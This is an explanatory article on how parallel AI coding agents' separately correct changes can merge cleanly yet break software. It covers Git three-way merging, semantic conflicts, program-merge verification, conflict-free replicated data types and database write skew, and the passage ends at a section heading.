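# When parallel AI agents' individually correct changes combine into broken systems

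## How parallel changes are merged and how a clean merge can still break software

Software projects keep their code in a version control system, most often Git, which records successive states of the files and lets several people edit separate copies at once. Each recorded state is a commit. A branch is a line of commits that starts from an existing state of the project, called its base, and develops separately from the main line until somebody merges it back. AI coding agents, which are programs that use language models to write and test code from a task description, now work the same way, often many at a time on one project.

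Parallel work can fail in a way that isn't visible in any single change. For example, two agents each write a change that passes its tests, a reviewer approves each one, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict, but the resulting program does the wrong thing.

A change normally reaches the main branch through a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Other people or agents review it by reading the edited lines and commenting. Meanwhile, a continuous integration (CI) service builds the program and runs its tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Review and CI both check one pull request at a time. CI tests either the branch by itself or a trial merge with the main branch as it stands at that moment, and neither includes other pull requests that are still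 open.

Agents that run in parallel usually get separate copies of the code, so that one isn't testing files that another has half rewritten. Git provides these copies through worktrees, which are extra working directories with their own files and branches but a shared history. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, advises using worktrees when tasks touch the same files. It also describes a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in its own worktree and opens its own pull request. According to Anthropic, new worktrees branch from the project's main branch by default, so agents launched together start from much the same base. OpenAI's *Codex app* also has built-in worktree support. However, members of Claude Code's "agent teams" do not get separate worktrees, and the documentation advises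 giving each teammate different files.

Worktrees keep files separate while agents write. But as *Claim Plane* (2026), a proposal for coordinating parallel agents, points out, worktrees do not establish that two planned changes are compatible. An agent in a worktree knows only the base and its own edits unless someone tells it about the other work.

### Three-way merging

To combine two branches, Git first finds their merge base, the nearest commit that both have in their history. It then has three versions of each file: the one in the base and the one at the tip of each branch. The base makes automatic merging possible. When only one branch contains a line, the two tips alone don't show whether one author added it or the other deleted it, so Git checks whether the line was in the base.

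Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*, divide the procedure into alignment and resolution. Alignment matches up the stretches of text that all three versions share, and whatever lies between those stretches counts as a change. Resolution goes through the changes place by place:

- If both branches have the same text at that place, Git keeps it.
- If only one branch differs from the base, Git takes that branch's text.
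- If the base and the two branches all differ from one another, Git reports a conflict.

*A Formal Investigation of Diff3*, by Khanna, Kunal and Pierce, is a mathematical study of the standard three-way merge algorithm for text. It gives the example of a six-line file, 1 2 3 4 5 6, which one person rearranges to 1 4 5 2 3 6 and another to 1 2 4 5 3 6. The algorithm matches lines 1, 2 and 6 across all three versions. Between 1 and 2, only the first person's version has any lines, so the merge inserts them, 4 5. Between 2 and 6, the base has 3 4 5, the first person's version has 3, and the second's has 4 5 3. Because all three differ, this is a conflict. Git writes both people's versions of the conflicting section into the file between marker lines and leaves the merge unfinished until somebody edits the file. If that person resolved the conflict by choosing the second version, lines 4 and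 5 would appear twice, because the merge had already inserted them between 1 and 2.

People who share a file often agree that one will edit the top and the other the bottom. Khanna and colleagues found that a long untouched stretch between the two regions does not guarantee a clean merge, because the algorithm can align repeated text in the wrong place. A clean merge is guaranteed if that stretch contains a line that occurs exactly once in each of the three versions. Source files usually have such lines, such as a function's header, so edits divided this way usually merge cleanly. But the theorem guarantees only that the two sets of edits will fit into one file, not that the resulting program will behave correctly.

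Git's merge also ignores everything that happened between the base and the tips. Git's manual page *Merge Strategies* describes a case that confuses people, in which both branches make the same change, one later reverts it, and the merge brings it back. The branch that reverted the change matches the base there, so under the second rule above it counts as unchanged, and Git takes the other branch's text.

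Since the procedure compares lines and never runs the program, it can report a conflict where there is none or miss one that exists. Schesch and colleagues note that if one branch renames a variable from n to n_people while the other changes the value on the same line, Git reports a conflict, although both edits could be kept. Git can also cleanly merge edits that are in different places but depend on each other, and this error lets broken software through.

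### From a reported conflict to a silent failure

Conflicts between two changes can be ranked by how hard they are to notice. A textual conflict is the easiest to notice because the merge stops and shows where it is.

A clean merge can also cause a build conflict, in which the merged code fails to build. In an example from Schesch and colleagues, one branch renames a function from mult to multiply, and the other adds a call to mult. Git merges the edits because they are on different lines, but the merged code calls a function that no longer exists. In a language such as Java, this code does not compile. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) describes a similar case in which one change makes a function require an additional input and the other adds a call without that input.

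In Python no compiler checks such names in advance. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes the same kind of clash in that language, where one change renames a helper function from wrap1 to bracket1 while another adds code that calls wrap1. The merged program loads normally and fails only when it reaches the call. The same pair of edits is therefore a build conflict in one language and a behavioural conflict, where the combined code builds and then does the wrong thing, in another. If a test happens to run the affected code, CI fails on the merged version and somebody investigates.

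Some clean merges break software in ways that no test catches. An example on the programming blog Haacked comes close. A program describes students, classes and enrolments, and each student record has a field for the teacher. Alice moves the field to the class, while Bob, on another branch, moves it to the enrolment. Git reports a conflict, but only because Alice also added an unrelated field where the teacher field had been. Without that addition, Git would have merged the branches cleanly, because both made the same deletion and their additions were in different places. The merged code would then have a teacher field in both the class and the enrolment. Code written for either design would still find the field it needs, so the tests for both could pass even when the two fields name different teachers.

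Studies use different terms for these rungs, which matters when comparing their figures. Here, "semantic conflict" means any failure of the combined code after a clean merge, provided each change works alone. Xu and colleagues use the term only for the behavioural rungs and count build conflicts separately. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) uses "dynamic semantic conflicts" for unexpected behaviour at run time. Schesch and colleagues group build failures and test failures together as "incorrect" merges. They also expect an incorrect merge to make far more work for developers than a reported conflict, because a reported conflict comes with its location and the competing texts, whereas an incorrect merge surfaces later as a bug that somebody has to trace. That seems right, though they don't measure the difference.

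### A cache and a bulk update

Xia and colleagues give a simple example of a behavioural conflict. A service stores prices in a database, and its code reads and writes them directly. Two agents start from this version of the code.

Agent A speeds up price lookups by adding a cache. The first request for a price fetches it from the database and keeps a copy in memory, and later requests get the copy. The copy goes stale if the price changes in the database, so A also edits the existing update function to discard the copy whenever it writes a new price. Agent B, working in a separate copy of the code, adds a function that updates many prices at once. It writes them straight to the database, as the base code does.

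The two patches merge without a textual conflict. If an item starts at 100 and its cache entry is empty, the merged program then behaves like this:

| Step | Database | Cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update to 80 | 80 | 100 | none |
| Read the price again | 80 | 100 | 100, where 80 is correct |

Each change is correct for the code its author had. With A's change alone, every price change goes through the update function, which clears the cached copy, so the second read returns 80. With B's change alone, there is no cache to go stale, so the second read also returns 80. A's change introduced a rule that any code that writes a price must also discard its cached copy. A rule like this, which must hold in every state of the program, is called an invariant. B broke the rule but could not have known about it, because it did not exist in B's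 copy of the code. Being more careful would not have helped B, because the line that repairs the merged program, which clears the cache inside the bulk update, would have crashed in B's copy, where no cache existed.

A reviewer who reads the two pull requests separately can miss the error in the same way. The edited lines in B's change show an ordinary database write, and those in A's show a cache that accounts for its one known writer. The error comes from how the two changes interact, so it doesn't appear in the edited lines of either one.

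Tests may miss the stale price even when they run on the merged code. A natural test for A reads a price, changes it through the old update function and reads it again. This test passes. A natural test for B runs a bulk update and then reads the prices. It also passes if the cache is empty at the start, because the read goes to the database. Only the sequence in the table, which reads the price both before and after the bulk update, exposes the problem. The same merge can therefore sit on the third rung or the fourth, depending on whether a test includes that first read.

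### What would count as an answer to "how often"

A rate needs a unit, and the candidates give very different numbers for the same events.

A failure rate that looks negligible per pair of changes may not be negligible for a whole project, because a project can have many pairs. Xu and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository (the project's store of code and history). Those 26,691 pull requests form 580,913 overlapping pairs, or about 44 partners each on average, though very busy repositories raise that average. Suppose, for illustration, that one pair in a thousand breaks and that pairs fail independently. A batch of 5 parallel changes contains 10 pairs and has about a 1% chance of at least one failure. A batch of 30 contains 435 pairs and has about a 35% chance.

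The definition of a pair matters just as much. When Xu and colleagues extended each pull request's open period by a week at both ends, the number of pairs rose about twentyfold to 11.9 million, but the share of pull requests with a partner rose only to 95%. Dividing by the larger number of pairs gives a much smaller rate. It is also hard to tell whether a failure was caused by the pair. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined 79 pairs of agent pull requests that conflicted textually although their own edits did not overlap. Of these, 48 could be rebuilt from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. The study could not determine whether each pull request already conflicted with the main branch, so some of the 79 conflicts may reflect an out-of-date branch more than a clash between two agents.

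Counting per merge is closer to what a project records, but one merge can combine a branch with dozens of changes that have landed since its base, so it is not the same unit as a pair. The failure rate also depends on whether the total includes merges that stopped at a textual conflict, which were never built or tested. Schesch and colleagues use a made-up example of 100 merges in which 85 are correct, 10 stop with a conflict and 5 are clean but incorrect. The failure rate is 5% of all merges, or 5.6% of the clean ones. The gap would be wider in real data with many textual conflicts.

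At a rate of one broken merge in 200, a team that merges ten changes a day breaks its main branch about every three weeks, and a company that merges a thousand a day breaks it five times a day. Merge queues are a response to breakage at the larger scale. They test each change together with the changes ahead of it before merging it.

Whatever the unit, the count depends on the tests. Schesch and colleagues use the project's own test suite to judge whether a merge is correct. This is about the only practical way to judge thousands of merges, but it counts a merge as correct if no test catches the conflict. Tests can also inflate the count if one of the changes was already broken by itself and only the tests run on the merged version reveal it. Xia and colleagues guard against this by running the same tests on each change alone and on the combination, and counting only the failures that are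 new in the combination. They warn that the rates from their constructed tasks do not estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

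## When two correct changes can be combined safely: the theory of program merging

When a test suite passes on an agent's change, it provides evidence only about the base program with that change applied. The merged program is different, and there is no direct evidence about it until someone runs or analyses it.

*Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example adapted from a merge in jsoup, an open-source Java library. A function that cleans up text removes surplus spaces twice, once directly and once inside a helper function. Two developers notice the redundancy, and one deletes the first call while the other deletes the second. Each change is correct, because each version still removes surplus spaces. The deletions are in different places, so Git merges them cleanly, and the merged function no longer removes surplus spaces.

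Each deletion was safe in the base because another call did the same job, but that was no longer true once both deletions were merged. Most changes are likewise correct only if certain facts hold about code they don't modify, and the other change may modify that code.

### Two specifications, one program

A specification can be written as a precondition P and a postcondition Q. A program meets the specification if Q holds after it runs whenever P held before. In 1989, Horwitz, Prins and Reps used such pairs in *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs* to describe a good merge. If variant A meets (P_A, Q_A) and variant B meets (P_B, Q_B), the merged program should halt and meet both specifications.

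Sometimes no such program exists. This happens when both preconditions can hold at once but both postconditions cannot, for example if one change must leave a list of orders sorted newest first and the other oldest first. More often a suitable program exists, but the text merge doesn't produce it. In the jsoup case, a merge that kept either call would satisfy both developers.

A vague specification can also make individually correct changes incompatible. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents write parts of the same class, and one stores the students in a list while the other stores them in a dictionary. Either choice is fine if the specification doesn't name a format, but the two parts don't work together. The full specification names a dictionary, so an agent that had it when merging the parts could work out the right structure.

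Horwitz and colleagues did not base their method on specifications, because programmers rarely write them. Even given two specifications, a tool would have to write a program that meets both, and no algorithm can do that in general.

### Using the base as a stand-in

They instead compared each variant's behaviour with the base's, assuming that any difference is intended and must survive the merge. Three-way text merging works the same way, but it compares lines of text rather than the values a program computes. Two variants, A and B, interfere if, from some starting state, the base, A and B give a variable three different final values, because no merged program can then agree with both A and B.

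The method represents each program as a dependence graph. Every statement and every condition is a node, and arrows show which statements use a value computed elsewhere and which conditions decide whether a statement runs. The slice of a node is everything that it depends on, directly or through other nodes. If a statement has the same slice in two versions, it computes the same values in both. The algorithm then takes four steps:

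1. Find the statements whose slices in A differ from those in the base, and do the same for B.
2. Join these slices, and the ones that are identical in all three versions, into one merged graph.
3. Check that every affected statement has the same slice in the merged graph as in the variant it came from. If one does not, report interference.
4. Turn the merged graph back into a program, or report interference if no program corresponds to it.

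The paper's running example is a loop that adds the integers from 1 to 10 and gets 55. One variant also computes their product, and another adds a line after the loop that divides the sum by 10 to get the mean. These two merge safely because neither changes anything the other uses. A third variant adds an extra 1 inside the loop whenever the running sum exceeds 5, so its sum is 63. A line-based merge would combine this variant with the mean variant, since their new lines are in different places, and the merged program would give a mean of 6.3 instead of the 5.5 that the mean variant gives alone. The algorithm reports interference because the mean now depends on a statement that was not in its slice before.

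When the algorithm produces a merged program, a theorem guarantees that the program halts from every starting state on which the base, A and B all halt. From those states, wherever A's final value for a variable differs from the base's, the merged program ends with A's value, and the same goes for B. If all three versions agree on a variable's final value, the merged program ends with that value too. A test suite can't guarantee this because it covers only the inputs that somebody chose.

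However, the guarantee applies only to a very small language with simple variables, assignments, conditionals and loops, but no functions, arrays or ordinary output statements. The method also needs an editor that tracks each statement's identity across versions. Comparing slices causes false alarms as well, because two different computations can give the same result. *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*, by Yang, Horwitz and Reps, later tried to reduce these by allowing for edits that rewrite code without changing what it does. Everyday practice changed little, and *On the Correctness of Software Merge* (2025) still describes merging as a task that people define intuitively and whose results they often accept without scrutiny.

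### Semantic conflict freedom

Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verified Three-Way Program Merge*, turned the same idea into a test for a merge that already exists, such as one that Git has produced. Call the base O, the variants A and B, and the merge M. Start all four from the same state, and write O_i, A_i, B_i and M_i for the i-th output of each. M is semantically conflict-free if the following holds for every output and for every starting state on which all four finish:

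1. M_i equals A_i whenever A_i differs from O_i.
2. M_i equals B_i whenever B_i differs from O_i.
3. M_i equals O_i whenever A_i and B_i are both the same as O_i.

The merged program must reproduce every output that either variant changed and preserve every output that neither changed. The outputs are whatever the programmer considers relevant, including changes to stored data.

The jsoup merge breaks condition 3, since the base and both variants return clean text and only the merge does not. In *Automated Regression Unit Test Generation for Program Merges*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2020) noticed that the formula Sousa and colleagues gave for their verifier would accept such a merge. That formula accepted a merge if conditions 1 and 2 held or if all four outputs were equal. When neither variant changes an output, conditions 1 and 2 hold whatever the merge does. Ji and colleagues corrected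 the formula by also requiring the merge's output to match the other three whenever those three agree.

The definition also catches the stale price that results from combining the cache and the bulk update. Suppose the price starts at 100 with an empty cache, and the input is a read, a bulk update to 80, and a second read. The base and variant A have no bulk update, so we assume they ignore that request.

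| Version | Price in database | Second read returns |
|---|---|---|
| Base (O) | 100 | 100 |
| Cache only (A) | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update only (B) | 80 | 80 |
| Git's merge (M) | 80 | 100 |
| Merge that also clears the cache | 80 | 80 |

The second read differs between O and B, so condition 2 requires the merge to return 80. Git's merge returns 100, so it fails. The repaired merge in the last row passes.

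The repaired merge passes only because the table leaves out the contents of the cache. Variant A ends with 100 in its cache and the base has no cache, so if the cache counted as an output, condition 1 would require the merged program's cache to hold 100 too. The repaired merge has 80 there, so it would fail the definition even though it is correct. Whoever applies the definition has to decide which values matter to users and which are internal.

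### What a verifier can prove

No algorithm can decide semantic conflict freedom for all programs. The proof uses an arbitrary program H to build four others, each of which takes a number n. The base returns 0. A runs H for n steps, then returns 1 if H has halted and 0 if it hasn't. B and M both return 2. If H never halts, A always returns 0, like the base, and M is conflict-free. If H does halt, A returns 1 for every large enough n. Condition 1 then requires M to return 1, but M returns 2, so M is not conflict-free. An algorithm that could decide whether any merge is conflict-free could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

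This means no tool can be right about every merge, but a tool can still prove many merges safe and warn about the rest. SafeMerge, Sousa and colleagues' verifier for Java, works this way. It lines up the four versions as one shared program with holes where they differ. It treats each unchanged stretch as an unknown function that gives equal results for equal inputs, so it can mostly avoid analysing that code in detail. It analyses the edits in the holes closely, then uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether the conditions must hold. A proof covers every input, within the tool's assumptions. A warning may point to a real conflict or only to something the analysis could not work out. SafeMerge proved 39 of 52 merges from real Java projects safe, taking half a second each on average.

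The assumptions matter a lot for parallel agents. SafeMerge checks one changed method at a time and assumes there are no conflicts in the methods that it calls. Ji and colleagues give an example of a conflict this misses. One branch changes a method so that it stores x + 1 instead of x, and the other makes the same change to a separate method for y. A third method, which neither branch edited, calls both with 0 and returns the sum of the stored values. The sum is 0 in the base, 1 in each variant and 2 in the merge. SafeMerge does not examine the third method because neither branch changed it. It also misses the stale price, because the cache and the bulk update are in different functions and the error appears only after a sequence of calls.

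### When interference is intended

The theory requires a merge to preserve the behaviour of each variant, but this requirement is sometimes wrong. Ji and colleagues describe a program that computes a person's income as salary. One branch changes this to salary plus stock income, and the other to salary plus rent. With a salary of 100, stock income of 20 and rent of 5, the variants return 120 and 105. No merged program can return both values, so every possible merge violates the definition, including the one that returns 125, which is presumably what both developers want.

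One change may also be meant to alter the other's behaviour. Suppose A adds a login check to the code that handles all of a website's page requests, and B adds a page. Anyone can open the new page in B alone, but in the merged program a visitor who isn't logged in gets a login form. This breaks condition 2, even though A was meant to have this effect.

Now suppose that A had added the check to each existing page separately. The merged program shows the new page to anyone, as B does, so every page passes all three conditions. But the merge breaks the invariant A introduced, that every page requires a login. Sousa and colleagues intend their definition to be sufficient for correctness, but not necessary. In this case it is sufficient only if the list of outputs includes the invariant itself. If one output is whether an anonymous visitor can open at least one page, its value is yes in the base,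 no in A and yes in the merge, so the merge correctly fails condition 1.

Da Silva and colleagues therefore distinguish interference, where one change alters the effect of another, from a semantic conflict, which is interference that goes against somebody's intentions. (Researchers who test agents' patches often use "interference" more narrowly, for a test failure that appears only when the patches are combined.) A program can sometimes detect interference automatically, but whether it is a semantic conflict depends on what the changes were for. In the loop example, a mean of 6.3 is right if the extra increments correct the sum and wrong if they serve some other purpose, and the code doesn't show which. It seems best to ask whoever set the tasks whether the reported interference is a conflict.

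### More than two changes

The same definitions extend to larger batches. Horwitz and colleagues note that their approach can take any number of variants, and Ji and colleagues adapted their test to Git's "octopus" merges, which join more than two branches at once. The earlier estimates for batches of 5 and 30 changes come from a general formula. A batch of n changes contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten changes make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. If each pair fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

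1 − (1 − p)^(n(n−1)/2).

At p = 1%, that is 36% for ten changes and 85% for twenty.

It is a poor assumption that pairs of changes fail independently, because they fail for shared reasons. Suppose that one change in a batch of ten alters a function that the other nine all use. The nine pairs that include this change then fail together. An average failure rate of 1% per pair means 0.45 failing pairs per batch of ten. If failures always come in nines, only 5% of batches have any, compared with 36% if pairs failed independently. Without any assumption about how failures cluster, the chance that a batch of ten contains a failing pair could be anywhere from 1% to 45%.

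There is also no single value of p to use in the formula. Xia and colleagues found interference in one of 834 runs on pairs of merged pull requests from Django, a web framework, but in 97% of runs on tasks they built around 12 of Django's helper functions. Whether two changes depend on the same thing matters far more than the number of changes.

*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (Li, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) makes this precise with a graph of the program's components, in which a line joins two components if some requirement depends on both. In the paper's example, a program must apply a discount exactly once. One agent adds the discount to the pricing module, another adds it to the checkout, and a third fixes an unrelated fault in the receipts. Alone, these edits improve the program by 2, 2 and 1 points respectively. The pricing and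 receipt edits together improve it by 3, but all three together improve it by only 1 because customers get the discount twice.

In this model, edits to components with no line between them in the graph cannot interfere, and their gains add up exactly. Li and colleagues prove that a coordinator can always keep at least 1/χ of the total gain, and that no rule for choosing among the submitted edits can guarantee more. χ is the graph's fractional chromatic number, which is roughly the number of groups needed so that no two joined components share a group. For ten unconnected components, χ is 1 and the coordinator can keep the whole gain. For ten components that all share one requirement, χ is 10 and the guarantee falls to a tenth. The result assumes that the graph has no missing lines. If one is missing, the coordinator may combine edits that interfere.

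Even a correct model of every pair can miss a failure. Suppose that a database allows 10 open connections and that three agents each add a feature that holds 4 of them:

| Features merged | Connections needed | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 4 | yes |
| Any two | 8 | yes |
| All three | 12 | no |

An agent that tests its change separately against each of the other two finds nothing wrong. If each feature held 2 connections, it would take six features to cause a failure, and any five would pass. Memory, time limits and quotas on outside services can run out in the same way. In the graph used by Li and colleagues, the connection limit is a requirement that depends on all three features, so lines join all three. The graph therefore shows the risk that pairwise tests miss, but it also flags pairs that would have been harmless.

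Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of changes grows. Ten changes have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty have over a million. But a project needs to test only the combinations it will run, and merging ten changes one after another produces only ten versions. Passing the tests on the last version does not show that smaller sets of the changes work. If the price cache and the bulk update are merged with a third change that turns off all caching, the tests pass with all three. The stale price then appears when somebody reverts the third change.

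## What conflict-free data types guarantee and which rules they cannot keep

Parallel agents often share data as well as code. Several agents might edit separate copies of one staff rota, task board or server configuration, which a program later merges. Git-style merging is awkward here because a textual conflict holds up the merge until somebody resolves it. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure whose copies always merge automatically. Some collaborative editors use CRDTs to let several people type in one document, and a research system called CodeCRDT lets AI agents write code the same way.

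The name "conflict-free" is a little misleading. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) guarantees that all the copies end up the same, but they can all end up in a state that breaks a rule each agent followed in its own changes.

### How the copies converge

The formal definition comes from Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*. Each copy of the data is a replica. An agent updates its own replica at once, without asking the others, and from time to time the replicas send each other their states. A replica that receives a state merges it into its own. If ⊔ stands for the merge, it must have three properties:

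- It is commutative: x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x, so the order of the two states doesn't matter.
- It is associative: (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z), so the grouping doesn't matter either.
- It is idempotent: x ⊔ x = x, so receiving the same state twice does no harm.

These three properties are not quite enough. Taking the larger of two numbers has all three, but if an agent lowers a number from 5 to 3, the next merge with an older copy brings back the 5. Shapiro and colleagues therefore also require the states to be ordered so that an update never moves a replica downwards. The merge must return the lowest state at or above both inputs. The simplest example is a set that only grows, where updates add items and merging takes the union of the two sets.

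Other structures take more design. Suppose two replicas of a counter both hold 5 and each adds 1. The merged count should be 7, but both replicas now hold 6, so taking the larger value gives 6 and adding the two gives 12. A CRDT counter instead keeps a separate tally for each replica. Each replica raises only its own tally, and a merge takes the larger value of each tally. If the tallies start at (5, 0), one replica moves to (6, 0) and the other to (5, 1). These merge to (6, 1), which adds up to 7. To allow subtraction, the counter keeps a second set of tallies for the amounts subtracted and takes their total away from the total of the first set.

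The resulting guarantee is strong eventual consistency. Every update eventually reaches every working replica, and any two replicas that have received the same updates are in equivalent states, whatever order the updates arrived in. No replica has to undo an update because of a conflict, and the guarantee holds even if all replicas but one crash. Shapiro and colleagues also define a version in which replicas send each other operations instead of whole states. In this version, operations made at the same time must give the same result in either order. They prove that each version can emulate the other.

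Strong eventual consistency compares replicas only with each other. It doesn't require the state they share to obey any particular rule.

### An empty on-call list

Suppose a team's on-call list holds two people, Ann and Ben, and must never be empty. Ann asks for a day off. An agent checks that Ben is still on the list and removes Ann. At the same moment, another agent handles the same request from Ben, checks that Ann is on the list and removes Ben.

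A CRDT can support removal by keeping two sets that only grow, one of people added and one of people removed. The list is everyone in the first set who isn't in the second, and merging two copies takes the union of each set.

| Replica | Added | Removed | On-call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the start | Ann, Ben | nobody | Ann, Ben |
| One agent's, after its update | Ann, Ben | Ann | Ben |
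| The other agent's, after its update | Ann, Ben | Ben | Ann |
| Both, after merging | Ann, Ben | Ann, Ben | empty |

Each agent checked the rule and left a valid list. The merge kept both updates, and the replicas all show nobody on call. Comparing the replicas would not reveal the fault, because they are identical. The jsoup merge failed in the same way when it lost both of its redundant calls.

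Shapiro and colleagues define a conflict as a combination of concurrent updates that may each be correct but together violate an invariant, and they leave which invariants a CRDT can support to future work. Their example is a graph in which every arrow must join two existing nodes. One replica adds an arrow from a node while another deletes that node. They consider three designs: hide any arrow that touches a deleted node, restore the node, or delay the deletion until all concurrent additions have run. The last requires replicas to wait for each other, which CRDTs are meant to avoid. They hide the arrows because they designed the graph for a web search engine, and broken links are normal on the web.

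A similar repair could work for the on-call list. Whenever a merge left the list empty, every replica could put back the person whose name comes first in the alphabet. The replicas would still converge and the list would never be empty, but Ann would be on call after an agent had told her she wasn't. A CRDT can sometimes keep a rule this way, by cancelling part of what one of the agents did.

### Write skew in databases

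Database researchers described the same fault long before anyone was coordinating AI agents. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. The safest way to run transactions concurrently is to make them serializable, which means the result must be the same as if they had run one at a time in some order. If every transaction keeps a rule when it runs alone, a serializable database keeps the rule too. Many databases offer weaker settings because they are faster.

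*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defined one of these, snapshot isolation. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data taken when it starts. It can commit (make its writes permanent) only if no other transaction has since committed a write to an item it also wrote. This is much like working on a Git branch, where the snapshot corresponds to the base and the check for overlapping writes corresponds to the check for textual conflicts.

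Snapshot isolation allows an anomaly called write skew, in which two transactions read related data and then write to different items. Berenson and colleagues give the example of a bank that lets either of two joint accounts go negative as long as their sum doesn't. If each account holds 50, the bank can allow a withdrawal of 90 from either one. But if two transactions each withdraw 90 from a different account at the same time, both read a total of 100 and commit, leaving −80. In another example, a set of tasks totals 7 hours and may not exceed 8. Two concurrent transactions each insert a one-hour task as a new row, without editing existing data, and the total becomes 9.

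The on-call list is a standard example. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (Ports and Grittner, 2012) uses two transactions that each check that at least two doctors are on call and then take one off. The database locks the rows that each transaction writes, but the rows are different, so the locks don't stop either transaction. An example in *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) shows the pattern in four steps: transaction 1 reads x, transaction 2 reads y, transaction 1 writes y, and transaction 2 writes x. Transaction 1 read the old x, so it must come before transaction 2 in any serial order. But transaction 2 read the old y, so it must also come before transaction 1, and no serial order can satisfy both.

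Ports and Grittner mention several ways programmers can prevent write skew. They can lock the rows that a transaction reads, add a dummy row that every such transaction must update, or declare the rule to the database if its constraint language can express it. All of these require somebody to notice the danger first. That was not feasible for the Wisconsin court system, one of the users that motivated their work, which had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries. Somebody would have had to check each transaction against every other one that might run at the same time, and constantly update the analysis. A project with many coding agents has much the same problem.

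Checking pairs of transactions would not have caught everything either. In another of their examples, one transaction looks up the current batch number and prepares to file a receipt under it. A second closes the batch, and a third prints the closed batch's total. The first then files its receipt in that batch, after the total has been printed. The first two transactions would have been serializable without the third, which only reads data.

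Ports and Grittner instead had PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, track what transactions read as well as what they write. It still runs them on snapshots but aborts a transaction when the pattern of reads and writes could lead to an anomaly. In their benchmarks, performance was less than 7% lower than with plain snapshot isolation. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), by contrast, describes an Amazon database that offers only snapshot isolation, and acknowledges that write skew limits which business rules its transactions can enforce. Customers work around this by designing their tables so that breaking a rule forces two transactions to write the same item.

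### Which rules survive a merge

Serializability prevents write skew, but it also makes transactions wait for each other even when no rule is at risk. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives a test for when the waiting is necessary, called invariant confluence. Transactions pass the test, and so don't need to wait, if merging any two valid states they can reach from a common starting state always gives another valid state. Every state along the way must also be valid.

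They prove that a system can keep an invariant without coordination if and only if its transactions pass this test. "Without coordination" means that no transaction waits for another, every transaction gets an answer, and the copies eventually agree. Suppose the transactions fail the test, so that two valid states can merge into an invalid one, and those states arise on two servers that cannot currently reach each other. Each server receives a transaction that breaks no rule locally, so it must commit it. When the connection returns, the servers have to merge into an invalid state. The system can avoid this only by making transactions wait, refusing one that is valid locally, or never merging.

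The on-call list fails because {Ann} and {Ben} are both valid, both come from {Ann, Ben}, and merge to an empty list. Bailis and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a database must always contain at least one user and two transactions delete different users. Whether a rule passes depends on the operations as well as the rule:

| Rule | Safe without coordination | Needs coordination |
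|---|---|---|
| Every employee has a last name | any edit | nothing |
| No two employees share an ID | taking IDs from a range reserved for each replica | choosing a specific ID |
| Every employee's department exists | adding employees; deleting a department with all its employees | deleting only the department |
| A balance stays above zero | deposits | withdrawals |
| A stored total matches its rows | any edit, if the total changes in the same step | nothing |
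| Somebody is always on call | adding people | removing people |

The last-name rule is safe because it concerns one record at a time. If the merged data contained an employee without a last name, that record must have come from one of the two copies, and that copy would already have been invalid. The balance rule depends on a limit that several transactions can use up together. The department rule is safe if deleting a department also deletes its employees, but the merge must then delete any employee whom another agent added to that department in the meantime.

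Many everyday rules can be kept without coordination. Bailis and colleagues checked the 12 rules of TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, and found that 10 need none. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence. Their prototype assigned each number in a quick step just before committing the order and left everything else uncoordinated. It processed over 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best. Agents could use the same method. An agent that spends ten minutes rearranging a rota needs to lock the on-call list only while it rechecks the list and removes somebody.

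The test also explains several failures of merged code if Git's merge is substituted for ⊔. The rule "every call refers to an existing function" has the same form as the department rule. Renaming mult to multiply while another branch adds a call to mult is like deleting a department while someone joins it. A limit of 10 database connections is like the balance rule, but sets a maximum instead of a minimum.

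Bailis and colleagues report that whenever a combination of rule and operations failed their test, they could show the failure with just two transactions, though they don't rule out exceptions. The connection-limit example, where the features fail only when all three are combined, is consistent with this because the test allows any valid starting state, not only the original base. Once one feature has been merged, the other two fail together, so testing pairs from the updated main branch would have found the failure.

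No algorithm can apply the test to arbitrary programs, so Bailis and colleagues classified common combinations of rules and operations by hand. They suggest treating any unfamiliar combination as unsafe. The test also covers only the rules that somebody has written down.

In the theory, the rules are fixed from the start, but a code change can introduce a new one. If "every page requires a login" had already held in the base and both agents had known it, the rule would have been as safe as the last-name rule, because every page either agent added would have had a login. In the earlier example, however, one agent introduced the rule while the other was already writing its page. Even a rule of the safest kind can fail when it is new, unless the other agents learn of it in time or each change declares what it relies on.

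### Agents writing code in a CRDT

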